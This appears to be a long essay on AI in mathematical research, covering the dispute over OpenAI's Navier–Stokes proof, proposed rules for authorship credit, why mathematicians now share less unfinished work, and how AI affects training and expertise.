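Lean could not have caught any of this because it checks proofs, not bibliographies. AGMAI later recommended that companies search the literature and cite whoever introduced an idea first, even if the model found it independently. Human authors already work under that rule, but it matters more for a model because nobody can trust its account of which papers it drew on.

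### The forced version of Navier–Stokes

A month later, a larger dispute broke out over the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The main equation is

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u* · ∇)*u* = −∇*p* + *ν*Δ*u* + *f*

where *u* is the fluid's velocity at each point, *p* its pressure, *ν* its viscosity and *f* any outside force, such as gravity or a propeller. A second equation, ∇ · *u* = 0, keeps the fluid from being compressed. Setting *ν* to zero gives the Euler equations. The prize problem is whether a flow that starts out smooth can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which mathematicians call blowup.

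Charles Fefferman of Princeton wrote the Clay Mathematics Institute's official version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which requires a proof of any one of four statements. Statement A says that a smooth flow with no outside force stays smooth forever. Statement C says that some smooth starting flow and some smooth force lead to a breakdown. B and D are the same claims as A and C, respectively, for a space that repeats periodically.

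The force makes blowup easier to arrange. Anyone can write down an incompressible flow whose speed becomes infinite and then solve the equation for the force *f* that would produce it. Usually that *f* also becomes infinite, which Statement C rules out by requiring *f* to be smooth. The hard part is choosing a flow in which the other terms become enormous but almost cancel, leaving *f* smooth.

OpenAI proved C and D. Its proof therefore settles the problem as Fefferman wrote it, but it does not refute A, which concerns a fluid with no external force acting on it. Most experts leave the force *f* out of the equations, and some may regard the forced version as a loophole, according to Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*. Fefferman told Quanta that he was "thrilled that the problem was solved".

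He called Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. Since 2013 most specialists had looked for blowup by simulating a promising flow on a computer and then proving that the errors could not matter. Martínez-Zoroa developed a method that doesn't use computers in his 2021 dissertation under Córdoba. It builds an infinite sequence of layers, each a flow without a singularity, and combines them into a flow that has one. Each layer needs only a smooth force, but the sum of these forces can be rough. By 2023 the two had proved blowup for a version of the Euler equations with a rough force. The remaining step was to make the combined force smooth.

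### Two accounts of one week

Buckmaster and Alpöge took up this method about a year before the dispute. Although Alpöge worked for Anthropic, Buckmaster described the project as a private collaboration and paid for his group's AI tools from his own research funds. In August they made the force smooth for the Euler equations. The rest happened quickly:

| Date in 2026 | Buckmaster's account | OpenAI's account |
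|---|---|---|
| August 15–22 | He and Alpöge find the Euler proof and check it in Lean | |
| September 1 | | Staff hear a rumor that two Millennium Prize problems have been solved, and try their new model on all the open ones |
| September 3 | He writes to a mathematician at OpenAI about a rumor, and the reply asks for details | |
| September 5 | | The agents finish the Navier–Stokes proof after 88 hours |
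| September 6 | OpenAI tells him about the proof in two calls and makes offers that he declines | The Lean check finishes, and the company offers a joint announcement |
| September 7 | He posts the Euler results and a statement just before midnight | |
| September 8 | | The company publishes its proof |

The two accounts agree on more than the news coverage suggested. In both, OpenAI started after hearing a rumor. OpenAI later realized that the rumor was about Buckmaster and Alpöge. The rumor that the pair had solved a Millennium problem was wrong. They believed they had proved blowup for an easier variant of Navier–Stokes but had not finished checking the proof.

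They dispute how much OpenAI learned. The word "forced" first made Buckmaster suspicious, because he knew of almost nobody else attacking the problem through a smooth force and doubted that a model would choose that approach within days from the problem statement alone. OpenAI says it gave statements A and B to some groups of agents and C and D to others, which covered every version. When a smaller group solved the unforced Euler problem, the company moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes.

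OpenAI's explanation is plausible. The force is part of the official problem, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published their method, and the agents could read a stored copy of the internet. OpenAI's paper cites both mathematicians and their collaborator Fan Zheng, as the European Mathematical Society pointed out. The version of the September 3 email that Buckmaster published mentions neither the equations nor the method. This doesn't rule out a better tip, and Alpöge had heard that information about their progress had reached OpenAI.

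OpenAI's descriptions of the proof don't quite match. Chief executive Sam Altman wrote that the approaches "appear to be different", according to Axios. But Sébastien Bubeck, who leads the company's mathematics team, said at a press briefing that OpenAI's Euler proof used totally different means from the pair's, while its Navier–Stokes proof followed a similar method, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. The similarity could come from both proofs building on work by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

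Buckmaster also worried about the drafts he and Alpöge had been writing, all of which they had put into Codex, an OpenAI product. When he asked whether the new model had seen them, he was told that it did not look up user data, but he got no answer about training. OpenAI has since denied that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before the two released it. It said it "cannot rule out that de-identified data" from their use of its products helped improve its models, though it called this unlikely. Buckmaster wrote that he did not know whether OpenAI had used their data and was not accusing anyone.

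Outsiders can't tell from the published record whether a particular draft helped a model find a proof. A model may learn a useful technique from thousands of conversations without storing any one of them in a form that can be found later, so even the company that built it might not be able to tell.

Even if every part of OpenAI's denial is true, the rumor still helped. It suggested that these problems could be solved, and OpenAI says the rumor inspired the effort. A mathematician who hears that a rival has succeeded also works differently. The usual rules of citation don't cover this kind of help, and until recently nobody could turn it into a finished proof in four days.

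The calls on September 6 were partly a negotiation over authorship. OpenAI says it believed the pair had also solved Navier–Stokes and offered to recognize their priority in a joint announcement. Buckmaster says he received two proposals. In the first, the pair would post their Euler result and OpenAI would post its Navier–Stokes result a day later. In the second, he alone would write the Navier–Stokes paper and acknowledge that an OpenAI model had solved the problem. He alleges that Bubeck wanted Alpöge left out because he worked for Anthropic, and that he was asked "Why would you ruin your career?" when he threatened to go public.

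If Buckmaster's account is right, the second proposal shows that a byline can be a poor guide to who did the work. He would have been the sole author of a paper about a proof that he had not found and, at the time of the calls, had not seen. Alpöge, his coauthor, would have been left off because of where he worked, although his employer had no formal part in their work.

### Prizes and later developments

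OpenAI now recognizes the pair's priority on the forced Euler problem and claims credit for Navier–Stokes itself. Since the pair's stronger solution in November, the first proof and the strongest known proof have belonged to different groups. Buckmaster had already said that Martínez-Zoroa deserved a Fields Medal for the underlying work. Martínez-Zoroa told Quanta, "It would have been nice to do this ourselves", and said he was happy for Buckmaster.

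OpenAI's proof came out in September 2026, so it could not win the million-dollar Millennium Prize before September 2028. Under the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems*, last revised in 2018, the institute will consider a solution only after it has appeared in a qualifying outlet, at least two years have passed since then, and mathematicians around the world generally accept it. The institute takes no direct submissions and offers no further guidance.

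OpenAI has said that it does not intend to claim the prize, so the institute avoids one awkward decision. None of the three conditions requires the solver to be human. The publication condition might still be hard for a machine's proof to meet, because journals normally want an author who understands the paper. The general acceptance condition could also lead to a dispute over the forced version, since everyone might agree that the proof is correct while some deny that it answers the question they care about.

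Grigori Perelman, the only previous winner, turned down the million dollars in 2010 and objected to how the institute had divided the credit. He said that Richard Hamilton, who had invented the method Perelman completed, had contributed no less than he had. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa are in roughly the same position as Hamilton.

The dispute changed some written standards. On September 15, the German mathematicians Alfes, Nikolaus and Thom (2026) published *AI and Mathematical Research*, which called for a rethinking of authorship and a rule against exploiting privileged access to other people's research information. Thom had a personal interest because he coauthored the 2019 paper behind OpenAI's result in group theory. When OpenAI released its next batch of papers in October, it published procedures for citing and revising them and promised better citations in future releases.

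### Five rules for giving credit

The *Leiden Declaration* opposes listing AI systems as authors. Its clause on the "humanity of authorship" reserves credit and responsibility for people, on the ground that AI "may obscure, but does not replace, the collective human labor" behind a result. More than 3,000 people had signed it by late July 2026. Timothy Gowers attended the workshop that led to the declaration but did not sign it.

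In *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration*, Gowers agrees with most of the declaration but says he doesn't know what this clause means for a case like the unit distance problem. People explained OpenAI's proof very well, and the model relied on difficult mathematics by people, but nobody credits a human with the solution, and he thinks nobody should. OpenAI had given much the same reason for not listing its staff as authors on its August proofs. The clause could still hold if a theorem can have no discoverer, but that is hard to reconcile with the declaration's own principle that results have specific authors who take credit for discovering them.

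Qi Guo, a mathematician at Renmin University of China, proposes in *Evaluating mathematical merit* (2026) to judge a paper by what remains after subtracting every part that standard AI tools can reproduce, even if a person did that part by hand. He compares AI to a high-speed train, which carries people a long way but doesn't choose the destination. Credit would go for choosing the problem, making a decisive observation, creating concepts, organizing a theory and taking responsibility.

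Guo applies the same subtraction to every paper because nobody can reliably detect hidden AI use from the writing. Treating every paper the same way removes one reason to lie about using AI. But it also means someone who spends a year finding a proof without AI may get no credit if a chatbot can produce the same proof in an hour.

Gowers imagines that person A gets a model to solve an important open problem in one attempt, with a formal proof to remove any doubt, while person B works out what the proof means and teaches it to others. He thinks B should get "the lion's share of the credit". That credit would be closer to the gratitude people feel toward the writer of a beautiful textbook than to admiration for speed or talent.

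He isn't sure the rule would last. Future models may explain proofs as well as they find them, and could write a textbook for each reader. He can imagine that theorems would then belong to nobody, just as most stars aren't named after an astronomer.

Daniel Spielman, a computer scientist at Yale, has a blunter rule that people should get no credit for AI output they haven't read. This sets a minimum but doesn't determine how to divide credit among people who have read the proof.

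The last rule is to name the model and the company that built it. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes paper under its own name. AGMAI also wants companies to name the model, but asks them not to use mathematical results as marketing. Guo thinks authors should normally say publicly what a tool did, such as searching the literature or repairing a proof, without naming the product. He thinks the exact version should go in a separate record for anyone who needs to repeat the work.

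### The rules applied to one proof

Suppose an amateur pastes a problem from a public list into a commercial model and gets a 40-page proof within an hour. A software engineer spends a week translating the proof into Lean and checking that the formal statement matches the problem, without studying the argument. A postdoc spends two months reading the 40 pages and writes a 12-page version that specialists can follow. The company that built the model did no work specific to this problem. The key idea comes from a 2019 paper by two mathematicians, which the proof does not cite. Other people who give the model the same problem usually get a similar proof.

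The rules would treat these people roughly as follows, though their supporters might fill in some cells differently:

| Rule | Amateur | Engineer | Postdoc | Company | Authors of the 2019 paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only humans are authors | may be an author | may be an author | may be an author | not an author | cited |
| Subtract what AI can reproduce | almost nothing | little, if a tool could write the Lean code | whatever a model could not have explained | outside the rule | credit for the idea, if judged by the tools of 2019 |
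| Most credit to the explainer | a little | a little | most | a little at most | credit for the idea, at least for now |
| No credit for unread output | nothing | nothing for the proof | eligible | nothing, unless its staff read the proof | unaffected |
| Name the model and its builders | named as the user | named for the check | named for the explanation | named | cited |

The amateur's credit varies most under these rules, from possible sole authorship to none. The company gets its name on the result under one rule and no authorship under another. The postdoc gets reasonable credit under all of them, although Guo's rule would remove credit for the explanation if a model could have written an equally good one.

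Subtracting what a current model can do would penalize the 2019 authors, because the model can reproduce their idea only after learning from their paper. Guo's rule therefore has to compare each paper with the tools that existed when its authors wrote it. A committee would still need to keep old models running or guess what they could have done.

People can also cheat under each rule in a different way. If only humans can be authors, someone can sign a machine's proof and play down the machine's role. A company could recruit a respected professor to do this. If committees give no credit for what standard tools can do, a researcher with access to an unreleased model has an advantage, because an ordinary chatbot won't reproduce the result. A hostile reviewer can also deny a researcher deserved credit by slipping the paper's main idea into the prompt and reporting that the model found everything.

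Under Gowers's rule, the amateur could publish an unreadable proof first and collect the larger share of the credit with a clear version later. Several postdocs might also race to explain the same proof, or have a model write the explanation and put their names on it. People could easily evade a rule against publishing unread AI output by claiming to have read it. Seminar talks would expose many such claims, but only from people who are invited to speak. Naming the model gives AI companies free advertising and a reason to choose famous problems over useful ones.

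The simplest improvement is to publish a statement of who contributed what alongside the byline. The disclosure in the paper on primitive sets is one example, and many journals in other sciences ask for a similar statement, using a standard list of 14 roles called CRediT. For the hypothetical proof, the statement would credit the amateur with the request, the engineer with the check and the postdoc with the explanation, and would cite the 2019 paper for the idea.

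This would make credit more accurate but not more equal. A hiring committee would still have to decide whether two months of explaining counts for more than an hour of prompting, and how both compare with a theorem that someone proved alone.

### Whether mathematics overpaid for being first

Marcus Zibrowius, a professor in Düsseldorf, thinks that AI companies are following rules that mathematicians made. In *Disgusted by AI?* (2026), he argues that the profession has always valued a new proof above a better explanation of an old one, whatever it now says about shared understanding. He points out that being the first to finish a proof can lead to a job, while a good explanation may win applause, and that hardly anyone writes a grant proposal promising a clearer proof of a known theorem.

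One of his examples comes from a lunch with an eminent mathematician who had worked through the summer holidays to publish a construction that an AI model had produced. Anyone who asked the model the same question would get the same answer, so the paper had to come out at once. The hurry was rational, but it added little to mathematics, since by that reasoning somebody else would soon have had the construction.

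Zibrowius also cites the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, and reads its principle that authors take credit for discoveries as meaning that only arriving first matters. This reading is too harsh, because the same sentence also makes authors responsible for correctness, which is useful to readers no matter who came first.

David Bessis, who left academic mathematics to found a machine-learning company, makes a similar case from his own career. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) jokes that under the profession's unwritten rules "definitions are worth zero points, expository work counts negative", and the best jobs go to whoever proved the hardest theorems. He quotes G. H. Hardy, who called exposition "work for second-rate minds". Zibrowius describes much the same attitude today.

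David Bessis considers two definitions in an old preprint to be better work than his most famous theorem. The hard part was sensing that a general framework should exist. With the right definitions, he says, the preprint's main theorem took only a few pages of fairly ordinary algebra. He never submitted the preprint to a journal, but he then used one of its definitions as the "magic ingredient" in solving the *K*(*π*, 1) conjecture for finite complex reflection groups, a well-known problem about symmetries. That theorem appeared in the *Annals of Mathematics* and permanently raised his standing. He calls the David who solved the conjecture a "social parasite" on the David who wrote the definitions, whom he considers the better mathematician.

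Mathematicians valued his definitions enough to use them. Other papers have cited the preprint dozens of times, and a 700-page book uses its language. But he got most of his professional reward for the theorem.

Another of Bessis's stories supports the defenders of priority. He announced what he considers his best theorem in a remark on the last slide of a conference talk and never wrote out the proof. He hoped a young mathematician would do it, but came to think he had "killed the incentive for anyone to write it up." If he is right, mathematicians do work for the credit of being first, and will leave useful work undone when someone else has claimed it. Jaffe and Quinn had warned about this in 1993.

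One argument for continuing to reward priority is that if recognition is a discoverer's only reward, as in Merton's account, removing it might leave people with less reason to spend years on a hard problem or to publish the answer. The argument is strongest for problems that AI can't yet solve, because there is little need to motivate people to find a proof that anyone with a $100 AI subscription could get within a day.

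Gowers doesn't think the pleasure of struggling with a problem justifies preserving the present system. GPT-5.6 Pro has twice solved, from a single prompt, a problem that he liked and had thought hard about, and he found this unpleasant. But he worries that keeping mathematics difficult would mean slowing it down so that a tiny part of the world's population can enjoy the struggle.

The other argument for priority is that it identifies who is responsible for a proof. A named author can correct mistakes, acknowledge earlier work and answer questions. Formal verification has taken over much of the work of correcting mistakes, and the August dispute showed how badly a company can acknowledge earlier work. Answering questions requires someone who understands the proof, and with AI that may not be whoever had it first. In the invented case, the postdoc is the one who understands it, so a committee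 that cares about responsibility has good reason to reward the postdoc more than the amateur.

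## Why some mathematicians now share less

Telling people about an unfinished proof is risky as long as most of the credit goes to whoever finishes it first. The risk used to be small, because a listener who wanted to finish the proof usually needed months. With AI, finishing it may take an afternoon, and some mathematicians have become more careful about what they say and post.

### How a question can cost its author the answer

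*Mathematics in the Dark Forest* (Anderson, 2026) shows how little effort it can take to work on publicly listed open problems with AI. Anderson, a professor at Ohio State University, took a public list of problems in his own field, algebraic combinatorics, and asked Claude to pick the three most promising. He then gave them to Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, adding no mathematics of his own, only encouragement such as "Keep going!" The models produced purported solutions to two of the problems, each in a couple of hours, and purported progress on the third. Anderson hadn't checked the proofs carefully, but if a journal had asked him for a quick opinion, he might well have said they were worth refereeing.

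Mathematicians publish lists of open problems to show others, especially students, which questions matter. Anyone with an AI subscription can also use these lists to choose what to try, and Anderson calls them "a bullseye painted on your field". Some people work through them in bulk. The website Left to Solve has collected 57,410 open problems and invites visitors to set an AI agent to work on one. Its front page has shown 75 agents working on 71 problems.

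A posted solution can hurt other researchers even if it is wrong. Spielman (2026) writes in *The Big Reset in Mathematics* that people are using agents to search the web for conjectures, feed them to other agents and publish whatever comes out. Someone who later finds a correct proof may think the problem is already solved, or feel obliged to find the mistake in the earlier paper first. People also have less reason to write a clear proof once an unclear one is public.

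Sharing a strategy reveals more than sharing a question. In *Mathematicians need to act* (2026), a doctoral student at Caltech describes an unfinished result that combines known techniques in a new way. Writing it up would take a person three to six months and about 70 pages. The student would happily explain the idea to another mathematician, because the work would deter most people and taking the idea from a beginner would look bad. But a frontier model given the strategy could perhaps write the paper for about $200.

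On the day OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, Tao (2026) wrote that promising problems had become the scarce resource. He warned that a rumor of someone working on one "can trigger a massive amount of AI-powered effort" before the original project has had time to develop.

### Secrecy before journals

Italian mathematicians of the sixteenth century had good reason to hide their methods, because they won reputations and posts in public contests. In 1535 Niccolò Tartaglia beat Antonio Fior with a method for solving cubic equations such as *x*³ + 6*x* = 20. He later told Girolamo Cardano the method after Cardano swore to keep it secret. But Cardano published it in 1545, after learning that someone else had found it first.

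Isaac Newton told Gottfried Leibniz about his calculus in 1676 through an anagram that gave the count of each letter in a Latin sentence. Newton could later use it to show what he had known, while Leibniz learned almost nothing from it. According to Gamburd, journals and academies then began giving priority to whoever printed a result first, so people secured credit by publishing their work instead of hiding it.

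In *Open problems, open mathematics*, a guest post on Tao's blog, Auffinger (2026) suspects that mathematicians talked openly about unfinished work partly because turning even a full outline into a proof took enormous effort. Tartaglia's secret method lacked this protection, since anyone who heard it could use it the same day. AI makes it easier to turn an outline into a proof, so sharing an outline becomes more like revealing Tartaglia's method. Gamburd fears a "road back to Tartaglia".

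### When sharing pays

Suppose that sharing an idea brings help worth *B*, that being first with the result is worth *V*, and that sharing raises the chance of losing the result by *d*. The author gains by sharing when

*B* > *dV*.

With the invented values *B* = 15 and *V* = 100, sharing is worthwhile if *d* is 5%, because the expected loss is only 5. If *d* is 30%, the expected loss is 30 and the author does better not to share. The expected loss equals *B* when *d* is 15%.

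For a mathematician deciding whether to share a problem or an idea, the risk that matters is how much sharing raises the chance that someone else solves the problem first. Mentioning work on a famous conjecture may add little to that chance, even if it is already high, because everyone has heard of the conjecture. Sharing adds more risk when nobody else has asked the question or tried the strategy.

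The risk of being scooped also grows with the time needed to finish. If an idea is public and there is a 3% chance each month that someone else completes it, the author's risk is 3% after one month but 26% after ten. Talking about unfinished work is therefore less risky for authors who use AI to finish quickly than for those who work without it. AI may also reduce *B*, the benefit of talking to colleagues, because a chatbot can now answer many of the questions people used to ask them.

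The value of being first depends on the person. It might be 30 for a professor with a permanent job and 100 for a student. If *d* is 30%, the professor still shares because the expected loss is only 9, while the student expects to lose 30 and doesn't share.

Hiring committees could make *V* smaller for students too. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) expect mathematics to move away from an "ownership culture" built on priority and publication records. They want committees to rely more on talks, discussion, oral examinations and mentoring. If that reduced *V* to 40, a student facing a *d* of 30% would expect to lose 12 and could share again. Giving substantial credit to the person who posed a problem would have a similar effect, because that person would keep part of the reward if someone else solved it.

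The inequality includes only the effects on the author. Other mathematicians learn from a shared idea, and if one of them finishes the proof, the field still gains the theorem. Not sharing can therefore be sensible for each author but bad for the field, so asking individuals to be more generous probably won't solve the problem.

### What people say they have stopped sharing

Several anonymous graduate students and postdocs described such changes in the survey by Brandenberger and colleagues. One respondent's group had presented unfinished work to a visiting graduate student. The group had agreed to use little AI on the problem, but the visitor gave the problem to a model and privately sent the group's leader a proof. The respondent wasn't surprised that AI could solve it, but found it "unnerving" that the visitor had given no warning.

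Other respondents had changed what they did themselves:

- One loved discussing ongoing work but was now afraid to, after seeing AI-assisted papers overtake collaborators' projects.
- One had become reluctant to mention even finished preprints on social media.
- One said that a paper could no longer include anything about open problems or future directions.
- One thought that publishing partial results had become impossible, because someone might quickly solve the full problem and leave the first paper unpublishable.

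Auffinger, who teaches at Northwestern University, heard similar things from colleagues, some of whom told him they would stop posting on arXiv. He also saw trainees rush papers out because others could quickly carry out strategies from their earlier work. He now advises his own students to be extra careful with work in progress, and says this makes him part of the problem.

These anecdotes come from people who chose to talk about the subject, and there seems to be no published measure of whether mathematicians as a whole share less. The record number of arXiv submissions in October 2026 is evidence against a mass withdrawal, but that total covers many fields and includes AI-assisted papers, which could hide a decline in other papers. Someone could compare how many mathematics preprints had a section on open problems in 2024 and 2026, but that would miss unrecorded conversations over coffee,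 where Auffinger thinks many discoveries begin.

Some of the caution predates AI tools. András Juhász of Oxford writes in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that he always thinks twice before discussing an idea. He says people sometimes steal ideas deliberately, and sometimes forget a conversation and later believe the idea was their own.

### What AI companies may do with a draft

Juhász compares that kind of forgetting to what happens when a language model is trained on a conversation. A mathematician who tells no colleague about an idea may still type it into a chatbot, and the company may train its next model on the text. Klainerman worries that unpublished ideas could then turn up in answers to other people. Tristan Buckmaster had a similar suspicion about the drafts he put into Codex.

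The companies' terms depend on the type of account. In late 2025 they were roughly as follows:

| Account | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Personal, free or paid | may train on conversations unless the user turns this off in the settings | users choose whether to allow training |
| Business or university | no training by default | no training by default |
| Payment by the token | no training by default | no training by default |

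In the fall of 2025, Anthropic began letting people with personal accounts choose whether to allow training on their conversations. It keeps conversations for up to five years if the user allows training, compared with 30 days for most other users. Companies revise such terms, so anyone with a valuable draft may want to check the current version.

Opting out of AI training doesn't remove a conversation from a model that the company has already trained, and the company still stores the text for a time. Every coauthor also has to opt out, because one person with the wrong setting can expose the whole draft. Visitors and referees need to opt out too, and they shouldn't upload other people's unpublished work without permission.

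For most mathematicians, the use of a draft to train an AI model is probably a smaller risk than a listener at a talk using an AI subscription to work on the same problem. A new model takes months to reach the public, and one draft is a tiny part of its training data, whereas the listener can start work the evening of the talk. But changing the setting that allows training takes only a minute and doesn't stop the author from getting help from colleagues.

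### Consent to training on published work

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* says companies should not train on authors' material without consent. It calls for mathematical societies to draft sample licenses and for publishing agreements to let authors opt out.

Gowers doubts that this would accomplish much, since nearly all new mathematics appears on arXiv before a journal publishes it. Once a paper is on the internet, he argues, its author can hardly ask companies not to use it. He also questions what right a company violates by training on it. Authors are delighted when people study their papers to become better mathematicians, so they would need a reason to object when a machine learns from them. He can imagine some, such as a fear that mathematical skill will carry over to more dangerous kinds of reasoning.

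His comparison with human readers is reasonable for published papers, but it leaves out scale. A student who learns a technique from a paper will use it on a few problems and can usually say where it came from, while a model can pass it to millions of users without naming the source.

The comparison doesn't work for private drafts, because their authors haven't invited anybody to learn from them. A company that trains on a draft may help a competitor before the author has published anything. Consent matters more for drafts than for arXiv papers, and it is easier to arrange because the company already knows whose account the text came from.

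### Rules that might make sharing safer

The easiest rule to follow is to ask before giving a model someone else's problem, as the visitor could have done with the hosts. One survey respondent noted that some mathematicians already ask around before starting on a problem, to avoid competition, and wanted more people to do so.

Such a rule should depend on how a person learned of the problem. Erdős published his problems because he wanted people to solve them, so Liam Price had no reason to ask anyone, but someone who hears a problem in a private meeting does. The rule would work best among people who expect to meet again, and would do little to stop a stranger whose AI agents search the web.

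The Caltech student goes further, saying that it is unethical to ask a model to prove a new theorem until the profession agrees on norms. The student compares a race between two mathematicians to prove the same statement by hand with a race in which one of them asks a model. The second seems worse to the student, who admits to having no coherent moral theory that forbids it and permits the first. The student would accept the use of AI on a famous conjecture if most researchers in that field voted for it, but a vote wouldn't bind an outsider or a company.

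Reserving some problems for students would protect the people with the most to lose. Juhász objects to keeping problems from AI, and compares it to cancer researchers refusing a quick cure because they value running experiments. The comparison is strong when people need the answer soon, but much weaker for a technical lemma that could wait a year while a student learns from it. A bigger practical difficulty is that a public list of reserved problems would reveal which ones experts consider solvable. Supervisors may do better to reserve problems privately, which is another form of secrecy.

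An embargo would let authors publish an idea and, for a fixed time, keep the right to finish it. Auffinger points to genetics, where the Bermuda Principles of 1996 called for the rapid release of DNA sequences. The Fort Lauderdale agreement of 2003 tried to protect credit for the scientists who produced the data, and gave responsibilities to data users and funders as well. Auffinger doesn't know what the mathematical equivalent would be.

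In one version, authors would post a plan with an end date, and journals would decline competing papers until that date. Journals could enforce this rule against academics who need publications, but companies that release papers on their own websites would follow it only if they agreed to. The rule would also be unfair to someone who had found the same proof independently, unless it made an exception.

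Authors who only want to prove priority can use a modern version of Newton's anagram. They can publish a digital fingerprint of a draft and reveal the draft later, much as First Proof's organizers posted encrypted answers. This proves the draft existed on a certain date, but nobody can learn from it or offer help in the meantime, so *B* is zero.

One survey respondent asked arXiv to reconsider its licenses so that preprints could stay free to read without companies being allowed to train on them. Such a license might support a legal claim over training, though the law on this is unsettled and differs between countries. It can't stop a reader from giving a conjecture to a model, because copyright protects a paper's wording and not its mathematical ideas.

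Mathematicians can keep drafts away from AI companies by running a model on their own computers, but that means using a weaker model. Klainerman proposes an academic consortium, with the National Science Foundation, universities and private funders, so that researchers don't have to choose between good tools and control over their ideas. It would run its own models or negotiate access to commercial ones, with enforceable promises not to train on unpublished work or pass it on. This would protect work that mathematicians enter into the models, but not ideas they share in seminars.

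Companies could also help by publishing their failures. Tao complains that they don't disclose negative results, so nobody can tell which problems are still hard for AI. Left to Solve already has a public "graveyard" of attempts its agents abandoned. If authors knew that the strongest models had repeatedly failed on a problem, they would have some evidence for estimating *d*, and they might often find it safe to talk.

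## Expertise, training and who will become a mathematician

Students learn much of mathematics from conversations about unfinished work, which some mathematicians now avoid. They learn the rest largely by proving things themselves, which a model can now often do for them. Because a doctorate takes three to six years, anyone starting one today has to guess which skills will still matter at the end.

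### Five parts of expertise

Research mathematicians choose problems, find proofs, judge whether those proofs are right and worth having, and explain them to others. Some also build theories that make later problems easier. AI has affected some of these skills much more than others.

AI has come closest to replacing people at finding proofs. The logician Jeremy Avigad wrote in March 2026 that "AI will soon be able to prove theorems better than we can", according to SciLogs' *The Mathematician’s Essay*. In August, Timothy Gowers pointed out that AI's best-known successes so far were counterexamples, as The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* reported. A proof has to cover every case, while someone looking for a counterexample can keep guessing until one object works.

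The disproofs of the unit distance and Jacobian conjectures fit Gowers's description. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result fits it more loosely, because one flow that breaks down is enough. But no single example could prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is a statement about infinitely many zeros, so by November his description no longer covered everything AI had done. Models still fail at most of the problems people give them. OpenAI's model fully solved only about 6% of the roughly 4,000 problems it tried for the October release.

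AI can also choose problems, at least from a list. Claude did this for Anderson, the Ohio State professor, but experts had written the list, and Claude was picking problems that a model could probably solve. People still have to decide which new questions deserve years of work. One young mathematician in the survey by Brandenberger and colleagues gets stuck less often thanks to AI's suggestions, but has missed obvious observations that the AI didn't suggest. Another expects AI to become better than people at formulating problems within about a year.

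Lean can establish that a proof is correct, but people still have to judge whether it proves the intended theorem and whether the result matters. Most of the technically correct answers that Google's Aletheia gave to Erdős problems did not answer the intended question.

AI explanations mostly extend what people can do. Some survey respondents read papers faster because they can question a model instead of waiting to see an advisor. Gowers thinks models are already "often pretty good" at explaining a proof on request. Yet the papers models write can be very hard to follow. One respondent's project stalled for several weeks because the respondent couldn't understand the main theorem of a relevant AI-generated paper, and none of its human authors could clarify much.

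Theory building still depends most on people. Terence Tao credits AI's success to "very mature theories and textbooks" in the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026). If he is right, AI should do worse in young fields that don't have textbooks yet. András Juhász of Oxford is wary of taking comfort in this, and warns that AI might become good at theory building next. He observes on Proofs and Prompts that most mathematicians prized problem solving until AI became good at it, and that people only then started saying theories were what really mattered.

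Mathematicians who can tell an important theorem from a dull one have generally spent years trying to prove both kinds. If AI takes over the proving, it isn't obvious how anyone will learn to tell them apart.

### The Fields Medalists' declaration

On September 11, 2026, three days after OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof, 25 Fields medalists issued a declaration accusing AI companies of using mathematical problems as a benchmark in a way that harms the science and the people who practice it. Tao posted it on his blog as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) and explained that it came out of a week of discussions, with no time for wider consultation. More than 7,200 people had signed it by September 16.

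The worry about expertise is easiest to assess as a chain of claims. The declaration makes most of them, and its readers have filled in the part about careers:

1. Mathematics aims at understanding. Solving a famous problem matters mainly as a sign that understanding has improved.
2. People gain understanding by struggling with problems, including ones they never solve.
3. Careers depend on results. When a model can supply the results, people have a reason to skip the struggle.
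4. Fewer people therefore become experts, while the number of theorems keeps growing.

Gowers imagines a pandemic that kills every mathematician and nobody else. The literature would survive, but nobody would know what to do with it, and reviving the subject would take decades. He fears that AI could have a similar effect if people no longer want to spend years becoming experts. Within a decade or two, there might be a vastly larger literature and no community that understands it.

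Gowers refused to sign the declaration and disagreed with its first claim. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) describes a spectrum that runs from mathematicians who want above all to solve problems, and value understanding because it helps, to those who want understanding and value problems because they lead to it. He didn't want to tell a large share of the profession, himself included, that their temperament was wrong. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026 and didn't sign either, is a good example of the problem-solving end. He most loves solving hard problems and being first, according to Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026).

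In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury" and thinks that truths nobody understands are worth having too. Juhász thinks the aim should be public knowledge, and doubts that researchers' personal growth justifies keeping AI away from a problem whose solution would benefit the public.

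At the other extreme, Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, calls theorems "the residue of the work, not its product". Bessis quotes William Thurston expressing a similar view.

The worry doesn't depend on settling this. People who care only about useful results still need someone who knows which results exist and which of them fit a problem in medicine or engineering. That changes only if AI can do this too and people trust it to.

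### Does understanding require struggle?

Gowers himself provides a nice piece of evidence that it does. When he was about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, starting with cubes. As he reconstructs it, he wrote down the differences between successive cubes, then the differences between those:

| Step | Numbers |
|---|---|
| Cubes | 1, 8, 27, 64, 125 |
| Differences | 7, 19, 37, 61 |
| Differences again | 12, 18, 24 |
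| And again | 6, 6 |

The last row is constant. He experimented and found that for *n*th powers, every number in that row is *n*!, the product of the whole numbers up to *n*, which is 6 for cubes. This didn't help with Fermat, but when teachers later covered difference sequences, he understood them much better than he otherwise would have.

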